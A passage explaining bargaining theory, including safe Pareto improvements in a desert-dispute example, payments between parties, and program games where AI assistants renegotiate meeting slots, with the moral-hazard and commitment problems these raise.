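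Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes, has taken it into account and still disagrees. If Bob has seen secret test results, Alice should try to obtain them before she bets. Critch leaves open the problem that owners might lie about their beliefs, or about how well they could do alone, to get a better deal.

### Making conflict less costly without agreeing on who would win

Another approach doesn't require the parties to say what they expect. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine an oil-rich desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each appoints a representative, who either demands the desert with an army or yields it. If both demand it, the countries go to war.

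The countries could agree to share the desert, but each may expect the other to back down. A country that expects to get everything won't accept half. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that a country might also claim to expect everything just to get better terms.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have acted. Here, both countries forbid their representatives to raise armies and tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

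| Representatives' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs the representatives must use | Real payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives work with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other result stays the same. Neither country has to estimate the chance of war or decide what would be fair.

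The pretence is essential because if the representatives used the real payoffs, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would then always demand it, and a country that would otherwise have got 2 would get only 1.

The guarantee holds only if the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way and ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. Their instructions must also be public and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country's do. A human negotiator might find it hard to fear an imaginary war, although her government could tie her pay to the numbers. An AI representative might be better suited to the role if both sides could inspect its code.

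Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the parties make such improvements possible in more situations. In one of their games, a clash leaves each side with −9, and the best result either can reasonably hope for is 5. With payments, the players can move every result halfway towards 5, so a clash leaves each with −2. This doesn't encourage recklessness, because the differences between results all shrink by the same proportion. With or without payments, a player should risk a clash only if the chance of the other doing the same is below one in six. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially more common.

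Parties still have to want to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if their first choices clash. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its user's favourite slot, the users don't meet and both get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by being willing to fall back on the smallest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. The users would then at least meet, though perhaps in the third slot, which is inefficient because either of the others would be better for one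 user and no worse for the other.

One of those assumptions is that nobody bargains harder against a program because it is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, compares the danger of harder bargaining to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A country that would have demanded half of the desert might demand 60 per cent once a clash no longer meant war, and its rival would then have reason to stay out of the scheme. Hasty commitments might also rule out a safe improvement later. For example, two AI systems could each commit to demanding 60 per cent before learning that the other had done the same.

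The organisation also suggests that rivals could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. This would save both from destruction, but states would need some way to hold the loser to the result. Suppose Bobbesia would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a real war, and it loses the simulated one. Its army is intact and it still has that 40 per cent chance, so it may decide to fight anyway.
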